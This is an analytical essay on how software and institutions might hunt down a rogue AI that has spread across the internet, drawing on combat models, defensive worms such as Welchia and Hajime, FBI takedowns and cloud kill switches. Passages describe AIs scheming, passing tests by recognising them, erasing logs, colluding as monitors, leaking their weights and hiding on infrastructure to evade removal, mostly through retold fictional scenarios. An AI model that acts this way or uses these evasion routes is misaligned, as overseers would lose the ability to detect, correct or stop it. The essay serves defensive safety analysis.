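Versions of Lanchester's equations are still common in US Army simulations, but real battles often don't follow them. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared the equations with daily records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fit well, and none was consistently better than the others. Robert Helmbold, who studied battles going back to 1600, found that the ratio of the two forces is a poor guide to who wins. One study of ants supported the square law, but another failed to confirm it.

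Analysts often compromise between the two laws by raising the numbers to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them. Combined losses in the near-peer fight are 2.6 times those in the lopsided one under the square law, 2.4 times under the compromise and 1.9 times under the linear law. It is therefore fairly safe to say that close fights between forces like these are more destructive, but the size of the difference depends on which law applies.

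A more serious problem is that software, unlike a dead soldier, can be restored from a backup. Suppose 950 defenders face 1,000 rogue units and lose 100 units on the first day. Under the square law they should lose, but if they can restore just over five units a day, they eventually win. A force of 500 would need to restore more than 50 a day. Quick recovery can decide a close fight but may not rescue a badly outnumbered defender. The rogue AI can replace its losses too, so much depends on who controls the machines. Defenders usually have an advantage here because they own most of the dedicated computing power. Backups are less useful if they contain the flaw that let the intruder in, since the same attack will work again.

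Lanchester's equations also assume that weapons keep working, as rifles do, but a hacking technique may become useless once defenders have seen it and fixed the flaw. This gives an attacker a reason to use its best techniques on as many machines as possible at once, before anyone can respond. Defenders have a similar problem, because a rogue AI that learns how they detect it can change its behavior. A real fight would therefore probably come in bursts, with quiet periods while each side looks for new techniques. That looks more like Hughes's missile battles than Lanchester's steady fire, and it makes the opening attack more important.

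The copying model would benefit more from better measurements than from better equations. Palisade's experiment gives a rough idea of how fast an AI can copy itself under easy conditions, but nobody was defending the servers, so it provides no estimate of *c*, the rate at which hunters would find and remove the copies. Crawley and Tanaka propose testing gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new generation of models. They also want to measure how quickly people shut down unauthorized agents. If such tests included defensive AI, they could show whether a given number of hunters is above the threshold before anyone has to rely on those hunters.

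## Could software hunt down a rogue AI that has spread?

The hunters in the copying model find rogue copies at a steady rate and never break anything else. Nobody is known to have built such a program for use against an AI. The closest thing to a design is Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper, which lists the capabilities hunting software would need. Since the 1970s, programmers have occasionally released self-spreading programs to remove other self-spreading programs, which provides some evidence about a simpler version of the idea.

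### Crowding it out or deleting it

Vermeer considers two kinds of software for an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens both human welfare and the survival of the US government.

Vermeer credits a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, with the idea of *digital vermin*, programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power on pointless calculations. This would leave the rogue AI less to run on, without attacking it directly. Vermeer compares it to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. Criminals already spread similar software, which secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The vermin would have to break into machines and stay there. They would also have to rewrite themselves fast enough to suit new kinds of computer and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally,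 they would have a kill switch.

This design is attractive partly because the vermin don't have to find the rogue AI or even recognize it. But that means they would slow down a hospital's records system as much as the AI. Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional, because stopping the AI may matter more than recovering afterward, and because the AI might find the switch and use it. That danger is real, but without a switch, people would have to clear the vermin as well as the AI from the computers they need for the recovery. Depriving a rogue AI of computing power also doesn't delete it. A copy could sit on a disk until the vermin were gone, so at best they would delay the AI.

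*Hunter/killer AI* would delete the rogue AI instead of starving it. Vermeer lists three requirements:

- It can break into computers, stay there and run its own programs.
- It is capable enough to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
- It remains under human control, or is effectively aligned.

### Can a hunter be both strong and under control?

Vermeer assumes that if a rogue AI can break into computers around the world, people can build another AI that does the same. This assumption looks safer now than in 2025, since leading models have broken into Zero Energy, the well-defended test network. But a machine may be harder to enter once a rogue AI controls it, because the AI can fix the vulnerability it used to get in. Vermeer mentions this problem for vermin, and hunters would face it too.

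The other two requirements may be incompatible. A rogue AI acts as soon as it decides to, so a hunter that had to ask permission before each deletion would fall behind. One that followed fixed rules would be easy to predict. Giving the hunter as much independence as its target would remove these handicaps, but people would lose much of their control over it. They could pair it with a second AI that blocks dangerous actions, but Vermeer suspects that this might restrict the hunter too much for it to win. The paper classes both designs as "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no agency, but a program that can outmaneuver a rogue AI on unfamiliar machines hardly fits that description.

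Vermeer suggests that if ability depends mainly on computing power, the hunter's advantage in computing power might outweigh the restrictions on it. People could give the hunter whole data centers, while a rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power on scattered devices and fight their defenses. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, similarly argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics. More computing power would let a hunter examine more machines and find more ways into them, but it would not help much if the delay came from an official who took an hour to approve each step.

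Data centers could also make the hunter easier to control. Its most capable part could stay in one, where people can watch it and switch it off, and send out only small, simple programs to find and delete copies of the rogue AI. The part that spreads would then be little smarter than an ordinary *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. But this arrangement needs a working network, which a rogue AI could disrupt.

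Vermeer concludes that AI tools are relatively more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, but still calls them highly speculative.

### Recognizing the target

Hunting software also has to tell the rogue AI apart from everything else on a computer. Ordinary malware often has a recognizable file, but a rogue AI could rewrite its code or retrain itself slightly so that its weights no longer match a known copy. If it began as an open-weight model, even an exact match wouldn't distinguish it from the copies that many people run legitimately. In either case, the software would have to judge what the model was doing.

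Even a small error rate causes many mistakes when the search is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 copies of a rogue AI are hiding among 100 million computers. The software hunting them finds every copy but also wrongly flags one clean computer in a thousand. If it deletes whatever it flags, it makes about 100,000 wrong deletions, ten for every right one. To make only 1,000, it could wrongly flag only about one clean computer in 100,000.

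The rogue AI's training data may also include descriptions of what the hunter looks for. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it. Their paper compares this to giving an enemy one's war plans. It calls for stronger secrecy and a computer with no network connection on which to study rogue AI in realistic conditions. However, secrecy would also prevent outside experts from checking the hunter for mistakes.

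### Reaper's easy job

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper to show that a program could move between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that could copy itself, then wrote Reaper to find the copies and shut them down. Kopriva (2021) writes in *50 years of malware?* that Reaper was almost certainly the first "nematode", a worm or virus that removes another.

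Reaper removed Creeper with no known side effects, but it worked in nearly ideal conditions. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson explains that at most 28 computers could have hosted Creeper and that their operators were collaborators. Both programs traveled through software that the operators had agreed to install, so neither had to break in. Creeper did not resist removal. Reaper could also keep a list of the computers it had visited, which would show when the job was finished. A hunter on today's internet would have no complete list of computers to check, so no one could be sure that it had removed the last copy.

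The interviewer asked Tomlinson whether modern Reapers could clear today's viruses from networks. After what he described as 45 seconds of thought, he answered, "I don't think it is practical."

### How Welchia's cure spread trouble

Welchia, also called Nachi, is the best test on the open internet of using software to hunt down other software. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected at least 100,000 Windows computers in a week. Welchia appeared a week after Blaster. It broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

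Welchia did a lot of harm, mostly by searching for more computers to fix. It tried up to 300 connections at once, compared with Blaster's 20, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat*. It first sent each address a short message to see whether a computer was there, and Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, reports that these messages flooded the internal networks of large companies. The repairs added to the traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* describes networks that failed because too many computers were downloading Microsoft's fix at the same time.

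The US Navy's antivirus software had kept the Blaster worm off its network but did not recognize Welchia, which slowed web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch for side effects and was about to install it. Days later, about 5,000 computers were still affected, and Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that technicians had to visit some sites in person.

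Other victims had even less to do with the contest between the worms. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Air Canada passengers stood in long lines at Vancouver's airport while staff checked them in by hand, and that the worm interfered with Kentucky state computers that handled food stamps and child support. The State Department couldn't screen visa applicants for nine hours because it had quarantined the network its screening system used. An official quoted in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* denied that the system itself was infected.

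Welchia repaired some computers, but it didn't eliminate Blaster. A year later, two months of monitoring still detected Blaster's attempts to spread from more than 200,000 internet addresses. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec told Naraine that Welchia was even preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

Welchia's most successful feature may have been its expiry date. Its author programmed it to remove itself from 2004 on. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of infected computers by then, and reported that network traffic returned to normal after the rest restarted and the worm deleted itself. Software that hunts a rogue AI should have an expiry date too, though an AI that learned the date could hide until it passed.

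The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver, in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), called the Navy's trouble with Welchia "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That goes a little too far, because Welchia was one anonymous person's untested work. A government could first test its hunter on replicas of real networks and limit how much traffic it generates. But Welchia caused most of its trouble by searching so aggressively, and a hunter needs to search fast to remove copies of the rogue AI before it replaces them. A slower hunter would do less damage but might not remove enough copies to defeat the AI.

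### Hajime and the locked door

The Hajime worm came closer to Vermeer's idea of denying an opponent its computers. In 2016 malware called Mirai was taking over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers. Hajime appeared that October, weeks after Mirai's code became public, and targeted the same devices. Researchers estimated at the time that it had infected 130,000 to 185,000 of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Hajime IoT Worm Appears to be Work of White Hat Hacker*.

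Once inside a device, Hajime blocked four network entry points with known weaknesses, some of which Mirai used. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* credits it with improving the device's security. But the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Hajime vs. Mirai, A Botnet Battle?* explains that Hajime changed only the device's working memory, so a restart erased the protection and left the device as vulnerable as before. Mirai survived, and criminals kept adapting its code.

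Hajime shows that a spreading program can stay under its author's control, since it accepted only messages signed with its author's cryptographic key. But nobody else could control it. Hajime left a back door on every device, and Symantec warned that the anonymous author could later decide to turn the devices into a huge attacking network.

It also shows that the first program to get into a machine can shut out the next one, whichever side sent it. This favors protecting machines before a rogue AI reaches them rather than hunting for it afterward.

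### Removal with a judge's permission

The FBI has removed malware from other people's computers with much less trouble, by getting a court's permission and attempting less. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that agents had deleted back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of US email servers running Microsoft Exchange. The agents sent each back door a command that made the server delete it. They did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware, so the owners still had to do both.

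In 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners took over the network behind Qakbot, malware that had infected more than 700,000 computers worldwide, and used it to send out an uninstaller. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, spying software it linked to China, from about 4,258 US computers and networks. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested beforehand to make sure it didn't disturb anything else.

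In each case the FBI didn't need a worm, because it knew exactly what it was looking for and could remove the malware through the malware's own communications. A rogue AI would be unlikely to obey a delete command from an outsider. The FBI's process was also slow. Removing PlugX took nine warrants, the first issued in August 2024 and the last expiring in January 2025. PlugX wasn't spreading in the meantime, but a rogue AI that doubled every ten days would grow more than a thousandfold in four months.

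### Who may act on someone else's machine?

Suppose a rogue AI has copied itself to a dental clinic's server in Ohio, a machine it rents from a cloud company in Virginia, and a university's computers in Brazil.

A private security firm can delete the Ohio copy if the clinic hires it, but it can't follow the AI to the other two machines without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, even with good intentions. A company that released its own Welchia could face prosecution.

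The same act exempts lawfully authorized work by police and intelligence agencies. Since 2016 a single US judge has also been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country at once. The FBI could therefore probably get a warrant for the clinic's server even if the clinic never answered the phone. Whether it could get one for the rented machine is less clear. If the AI paid with money it had earned and hacked nobody, it may have committed no crime there. Otto and SammyDMartin note that police can act only once someone breaks a law, so they could not stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal means.

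The Brazilian copy is a matter for Brazil's police, unless Brazil agrees to let others act. An army could go after it without Brazil's agreement, but would have to follow the laws of war. Armies also typically may not act against their own citizens, so an army would be the wrong force for the copies in Ohio and Virginia. An intelligence service could delete the Brazilian copy in secret. Its own country's law might allow this, but Brazil's probably would not, and Brazil could regard the deletion as a hostile act.

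Permission from the AI's owner would help too. An owner whose AI has escaped might let others stop it. But Otto and SammyDMartin point out that an owner might not consider the AI a threat, or might even want it to take over. Without the owner's permission, they think perhaps only the police could act.

None of this restrains the rogue AI. People who run a defensive AI can go to prison or lose their company if the AI breaks the law. A rogue AI faces neither penalty, and Generous and colleagues doubt that legal liability, sanctions or even force would deter it. It can enter all three machines on the same afternoon, while the defenders need a client's consent, a warrant and a foreign government's help.

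Governments could narrow the gap by giving defensive AI wider powers. Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules could threaten citizens and would be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger. Generous and colleagues want dedicated teams and resources ready before an AI escapes, with legislation to support them. A law written in advance could at least specify who may start a hunt, on which machines, and when it has to end, so that officials wouldn't have to make those decisions under the pressure of an emergency.

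### What owners and cloud companies can do

A company can do much of this work on its own network without software that hunts. It already has Reaper's advantages there, because it has permission to act, can list its machines and doesn't have to break into them. It can also cut off what an agent needs to operate. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the agent's credentials. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face.

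These systems work only if someone notices the problem. In tests Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 4.6, its monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Better models should catch more attacks, but the agents they monitor will also be more capable.

Cloud companies can act on a much larger scale. Mirai could run on a webcam, but a large AI model needs powerful chips and a lot of memory, and cloud companies own many of the machines that have them. They can suspend a customer's account or switch off a server without hacking anything. Axios points out that there is no single machine to switch off, since a strong AI can run across many computers and systems, so several companies might have to act together. They also can't always see what their customers are running, and shutting down the wrong customer could take a hospital or a bank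 offline.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more thorough version in which advanced chips would stop working without a valid license. This could cut off a rogue AI even on stolen machines. But the technology would have to withstand determined tampering, countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate, and chips already in use might not have the feature.

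Hunting software might still be useful for the computers that remain, such as neglected ones whose owners can't be found, or those in data centers in countries that refuse to help. The hunt would also be much safer if owners and cloud companies had already dealt with most machines. Software that wrongly flags one clean computer in a thousand makes 100,000 mistakes when it searches 100 million computers, but only 1,000 when it searches a million.

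## Could the defending AI itself become the danger?

A defending AI might delete clean files by mistake, but a worse possibility is that it does the kind of harm people built it to prevent. It may never have been aligned, a rogue AI may persuade or hijack it, someone may steal it, or it may escape. It may also work perfectly for owners who use it to seize power. No single remedy covers all of these cases. Better security wouldn't fix a defender that was misaligned from the start, and owners could still use a better-aligned one to seize power.

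### A defender that was never aligned

People would naturally assign defense to their most capable AI, which is also the hardest for them to check. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the leading company puts its newest system, Agent-4, in charge of cybersecurity because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. Copies of the older Agent-3 review every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are and is secretly working against the company. A real company would face the same choice, since a weaker defender is easier to check but more likely to lose.

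Security work would also give a misaligned AI good cover. In most jobs, an AI that collected passwords, searched for weaknesses and read private messages would alarm people, but a defender may do all of this every day. A misaligned defender could also do the job well for years, because catching intruders would earn it more trust. Testing might not expose it. In the story, Agent-4's tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it can recognize them and pass.

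Even a small chance that the defending AI is secretly misaligned can cancel much of the benefit of defense. In the invented figures from the start, defensive AI lowered the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 4%, and a misaligned defender would cause a catastrophe half the time. That adds 2 points of risk, which leaves a net benefit of 1 point.

People could ask a second AI to investigate the first, but they might not know which one to believe. AI Futures Project's follow-up to AI 2027, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a scenario in which the US government orders Agent-4 and an aligned rival, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's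 record. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, but a copy has already reached China. The scenario's author thinks the honest side has an advantage in the long run because false stories contain inconsistencies, but people may not have time to find them in an emergency.

### When the rogue AI and the defender share a flaw

In a *correlated failure*, several AI systems fail together because they share training, design or weaknesses. Suppose a company's training accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, and one copy goes rogue. If the company deploys another version of the same model against it, that version may also have learned to hide its mistakes.

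How much this matters depends on how closely the failures are linked. Suppose each of two systems fails 10% of the time:

- If their failures are independent, both fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.
- If their failures are fully correlated, both fail 10% of the time.

An independent second system therefore cuts the risk tenfold, while a fully correlated one adds nothing. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two chances of failure and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures:

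**Chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

When both chances are 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times *ρ*.

To measure the correlation, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. Under one of the methods that read these judgments from the models' internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the 10% example, switching to a different family would lower the chance that both systems fail from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving each system's failure rate would lower it to 2.0%.

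In the experiment itself, diversity helped even less. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another method of reading the internal activity, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% against 8.9%. One reason is that a model from another family can make different mistakes but also more of them.

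Models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the companies also train their models on much of the same internet text and refine them in similar ways.

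The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and people are likely to rely more on AI oversight as that happens.

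All these experiments measured wrong answers, not harmful goals. Two models can get the same question wrong without both turning against people, so misalignment could be more or less correlated across models than these errors were. But shared mistakes are still dangerous, because a rogue AI could use the same deception to get past two monitors.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can catch some errors shared by two monitors, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, people could ask both monitors whether a program is safe and, separately, whether it is unsafe. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both consistently call a dangerous program safe, the check misses the error.

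### Can a rogue AI turn the defender?

A rogue AI could influence a defender through the messages, file names and code it leaves behind, because the defender has to read them. It might pretend to be part of an authorized test, or argue that the defender's orders are illegal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the agents involved in the July break-in adopted their peers' goals, while others refused to take part.

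When the two sides are nearly equal, even a few defenders changing sides could decide the fight, because each one weakens the defenders and strengthens the enemy. In the earlier example, 1,000 defenders beat 950 equally effective rogue units. If 26 defenders changed sides, 974 would face 976 and lose. Against 500 rogue units, more than 250 would have to change sides. Using copies of one model for the whole force makes many defections more likely, since an argument that works on one copy may work on many others.

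A rogue AI could also hijack the defender by stealing its passwords or taking over the system that sends it updates. Anyone who stole the key that signed the Hajime worm's commands, for example, could have controlled every infected device. A defender that thousands of companies had installed would be an even more attractive target. Its developer could split the key that signs its updates among several people, but this would slow updates in an emergency.

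### Would rival AIs make a deal?

In AI 2027's darker ending, two AIs collude, although some people hope that AIs with different goals will keep each other in check. By 2028 the United States has Agent-5 and China has DeepCent-2, both secretly misaligned in somewhat different ways. Each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and gains more control over the arsenal. The AIs then propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, that is supposed to help everyone flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise that the two AIs made between their goals to avoid fighting each other, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

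In a response to the scenario, Gatlen doubts that such a deal would work. If one AI is much more capable, the weaker one can't verify that the stronger is designing their successor honestly. An AI's goals are also spread throughout its network, so combining two sets of goals could be very hard. The work might take so long that people notice or someone builds a better model first.

Gatlen also considers a simpler deal, in which the AIs hold a lottery instead of fighting. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of taking control and its rival a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance and its rival a 20% chance would double both AIs' chances, but nobody could make the loser delete itself.

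The 2026 follow-up tries to address the problem of enforcement. Agent-4 joins forces with a misaligned Chinese AI, and they can trust each other only because neither can seize power alone. Later they threaten humanity with conventional and biological weapons and offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. The pair would probably lose a war, but Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths it would cause, so it negotiates on those terms and reports them to the White House, which agrees. To enforce the deal at first, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The aligned defender doesn't betray anyone in this story, but its concern for human life makes it easier to threaten.

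A treaty to divide the universe is hard to keep because each side has to give something up and trust the other to do the same. A monitor that stays silent about a rogue AI gives up very little and can start reporting it at any time, so the arrangement needs no enforcement. In AI 2027, the company has Agent-4 help monitor Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to serve Agent-4's interests, and the two collude. Silence like this seems a more realistic danger for defensive AI than a treaty. It is especially likely between related systems, which may already have the same goals. Developers can test for it by having another AI pose as a rogue and seeing whether the monitor reports it, though a capable monitor might recognize the test.

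### Theft, escape and a larger stock of dangerous systems

A defending AI able to defeat a rogue AI would have many of the same dangerous abilities. Anyone who steals its weights gets those abilities too, and may be able to retrain it to ignore its restrictions. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Chinese hackers steal models from the leading American company twice. The second theft succeeds because Agent-4, an AI that helps run the company's security, lets the hackers in. Agent-4 later leaks its own weights onto public websites, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

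Each additional system of this kind is another that could be stolen or escape. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of theft or escape, independently of the others. If the world has five of them, the chance of losing at least one within ten years is about 40%. If it has 20, because many governments and companies want their own, the chance is about 87%. Most losses might not lead to a catastrophe, but each would either give a thief the system's capabilities or add another rogue AI.

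Besides the finished defenders, developers would train prototypes and would need practice opponents for the hunters. A realistic practice opponent is an AI that spreads, hides and resists removal, so a laboratory preparing for rogue AI might have to build something very close to one. If it escaped, the harm would count under B, the term in the formula for the change in risk that covers rogue systems created by the build-up itself.

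A defending AI adds less danger if ordinary models can already do what it does. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended test network, and OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose model. A company that uses such a model to find flaws in its own software adds little danger. Training a model to spread by itself and resist removal adds much more, because few people would otherwise have a good reason to build one.

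### Owners who use the defender to seize power

A defender can be perfectly aligned and still be dangerous, because the people it obeys may intend to seize power. Suppose a government builds software that can search every computer in the country for rogue AI. The same software could find the opposition's membership lists, delete a journalist's files or disable a rival company's AI. Whoever runs it may also decide what counts as rogue. A ruler who wants to misuse the police needs thousands of officers to cooperate, and some may refuse, but an obedient AI removes that check.

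*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a US government project to develop advanced AI and control its development worldwide. It rates the risk of bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as high for that project and as medium even for the plan it recommends, an international halt to advanced AI development. A worldwide hunt for rogue AI could require a similar concentration of power, at least temporarily, and governments do not always give up emergency powers when the emergency ends.

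Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method of building AI could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons." Partly for this reason, his research nonprofit, LawZero, has a prominent board to help it make difficult decisions, though the board could not restrain a government that copied the method.

### Safer defenders and what they cost

Bengio's main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training it on data that separates facts from claims. If a website says that a program is harmless, the data would record only that the website said so, and the system would have to work out whether the claim is true. Training would reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for its answers' effects on the world. It would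 therefore have no direct incentive to give answers that win it influence.

Such a system could check a more active defender's decisions. For example, before the defender disconnected a hospital's network, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the added risk was too high. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training pushes it toward that rare pattern.

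Much depends on those assumptions, and the paper gives requirements rather than a finished method for separating facts from claims. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people, such as an owner using the system to seize power. Honest mistakes are a particular concern here because the system would have little data about how rogue AIs behave in the wild.

A predictor is a less effective defender mainly because it can warn people about a rogue AI but can't pursue it. If people connect it to an agent that can, they bring back some of the danger they were trying to avoid, and each check takes time. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports critics' worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, since the leading models are advancing fast and cost so much to match. Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent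 without losing its safety guarantees. That would restore much of the lost effectiveness, but the defender would again be a powerful system that someone could misuse.

Narrow tools are easier to build today, and they are a good choice for protection. An AI that knows only a power grid's normal readings can't talk an employee into anything or break into another company, so a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing it. But narrow tools are a poor choice for pursuit, because that same AI can't follow a rogue AI from the power grid to a bank. People could combine many narrow tools, but something would have to coordinate them, and a coordinator clever enough to outwit a rogue AI would no longer be narrow.

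Using defenders from different developers makes it harder for one flaw or one misaligned defender to defeat them all. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of intrusions, and their misses have the cross-family correlation of 0.26. If either can raise the alarm, together they miss only 3.3% of intrusions but raise more false alarms. If both have to agree before they delete anything, one misaligned monitor can't delete files alone, but together they miss about 17% of intrusions. The second-best developer's model may also be less accurate, which could cancel the benefit. And if more developers have powerful defenders, there are more systems to steal.

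Limiting the defender's authority is useful whether it is stolen or misaligned. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists principles for managing AI agents that include human oversight, interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Least privilege barely limits a monitor's usefulness, because it can read logs and raise alarms without being able to delete anything. A thief would gain little from stealing such a monitor, and if it were misaligned, it could do harm mainly by failing to raise alarms.

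The limits hinder a hunter much more. If a rogue AI's copies double every day, an eight-hour wait for approval lets them grow by 26%. If such waits halve the rate at which each hunter clears copies, the number of hunters needed in the copying model doubles from 231 to 462. Vermeer worries about this kind of handicap. People can save some time by approving reversible steps in advance, such as disconnecting an infected machine, and reviewing only irreversible steps case by case.

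Owners can remove limits they set for themselves, so protection against a seizure of power requires someone else to hold part of the authority over the defending AI. For example, the defending AI could stop working unless a court renewed its permission every few days. But the court would then become a target, because the rogue AI could shut down the defense by keeping the court offline for a week.

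## What harm would the fight do to people?

A defensive AI that stays aligned and under human control could still hurt people, because it would fight on machines they depend on. Hospitals, water companies and banks use the same networks and power grids as everyone else, and many rent computers in shared data centers. A rogue AI could rent a server in the data center that stores a hospital's patient records, or break into the hospital's own computers and run there. If defenders cut the power to the data center, doctors lose access to the records.

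A rogue AI would have a reason to hide on machines that control things like water pumps, because defenders would hesitate to switch them off. A copy there might outlast one on a forgotten web server.

Operations against ordinary malware have already harmed bystanders in this way. In 2014 Microsoft got a court order giving it control of 23 internet domains to stop two *botnets*, or networks of hacked computers under criminals' control. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, this shut down the botnets, but also a service that millions of innocent people used to give their computers a stable name online. No-IP, which runs the service, counted nearly five million names offline, belonging to 1.8 million customers. Microsoft began returning the domains two days later. The case shows that court approval does not by itself protect bystanders.

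The rogue AI's attacks could harm people, and so could countermeasures against it or against a harmless system that defenders mistake for a rogue one. A stronger defense should reduce the harm from attacks, but it can increase the harm from countermeasures and mistakes.

### Harm from the rogue AI's attacks

Criminals have already disrupted patients' care by attacking hospital computers. In 2017 the WannaCry virus, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 80 British hospitals. Ambulances had to go elsewhere, and hospitals canceled operations and delayed cancer care. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes these effects and finds that an attack can also disrupt nearby hospitals that were not attacked. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to let their victims recover, but a rogue AI might not.

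A rogue AI could also hurt people directly through machines that move. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that RAND ran with researchers and current and former US officials. In the fictional scenario, AI agents attack self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. These kinds of systems exist today, but the scenario isn't evidence that such an attack is likely.

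An attack counts as harm from the fight (H in the formula for the change in risk) only if the fight caused it. If the rogue AI would have shut off a city's water anyway, the shutoff doesn't count. But a rogue AI that is losing might attack the water supply to distract the defenders or to bargain for its survival. It would have more time for this if the two sides were nearly equal, and such fights also tend to be more destructive overall.

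### Harm from the defense

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security program that watches computers for intruders, crashed computers around the world. The update was supposed to help Falcon gather data on new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the update did not repair the crashed computers, so someone had to go to each one and fix it by hand, which took some organizations days.

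Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost $1.9 billion and banks $1.1 billion, while manufacturers, which have far more revenue, lost only $36 million. Parametrix sells insurance against computer outages, so it may benefit from large estimates, but its figure also leaves out smaller companies and most losses outside the United States.

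In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied. Of nearly 1,100 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as monitoring fetuses or giving doctors access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The researchers measured the outage from outside the hospitals, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed.

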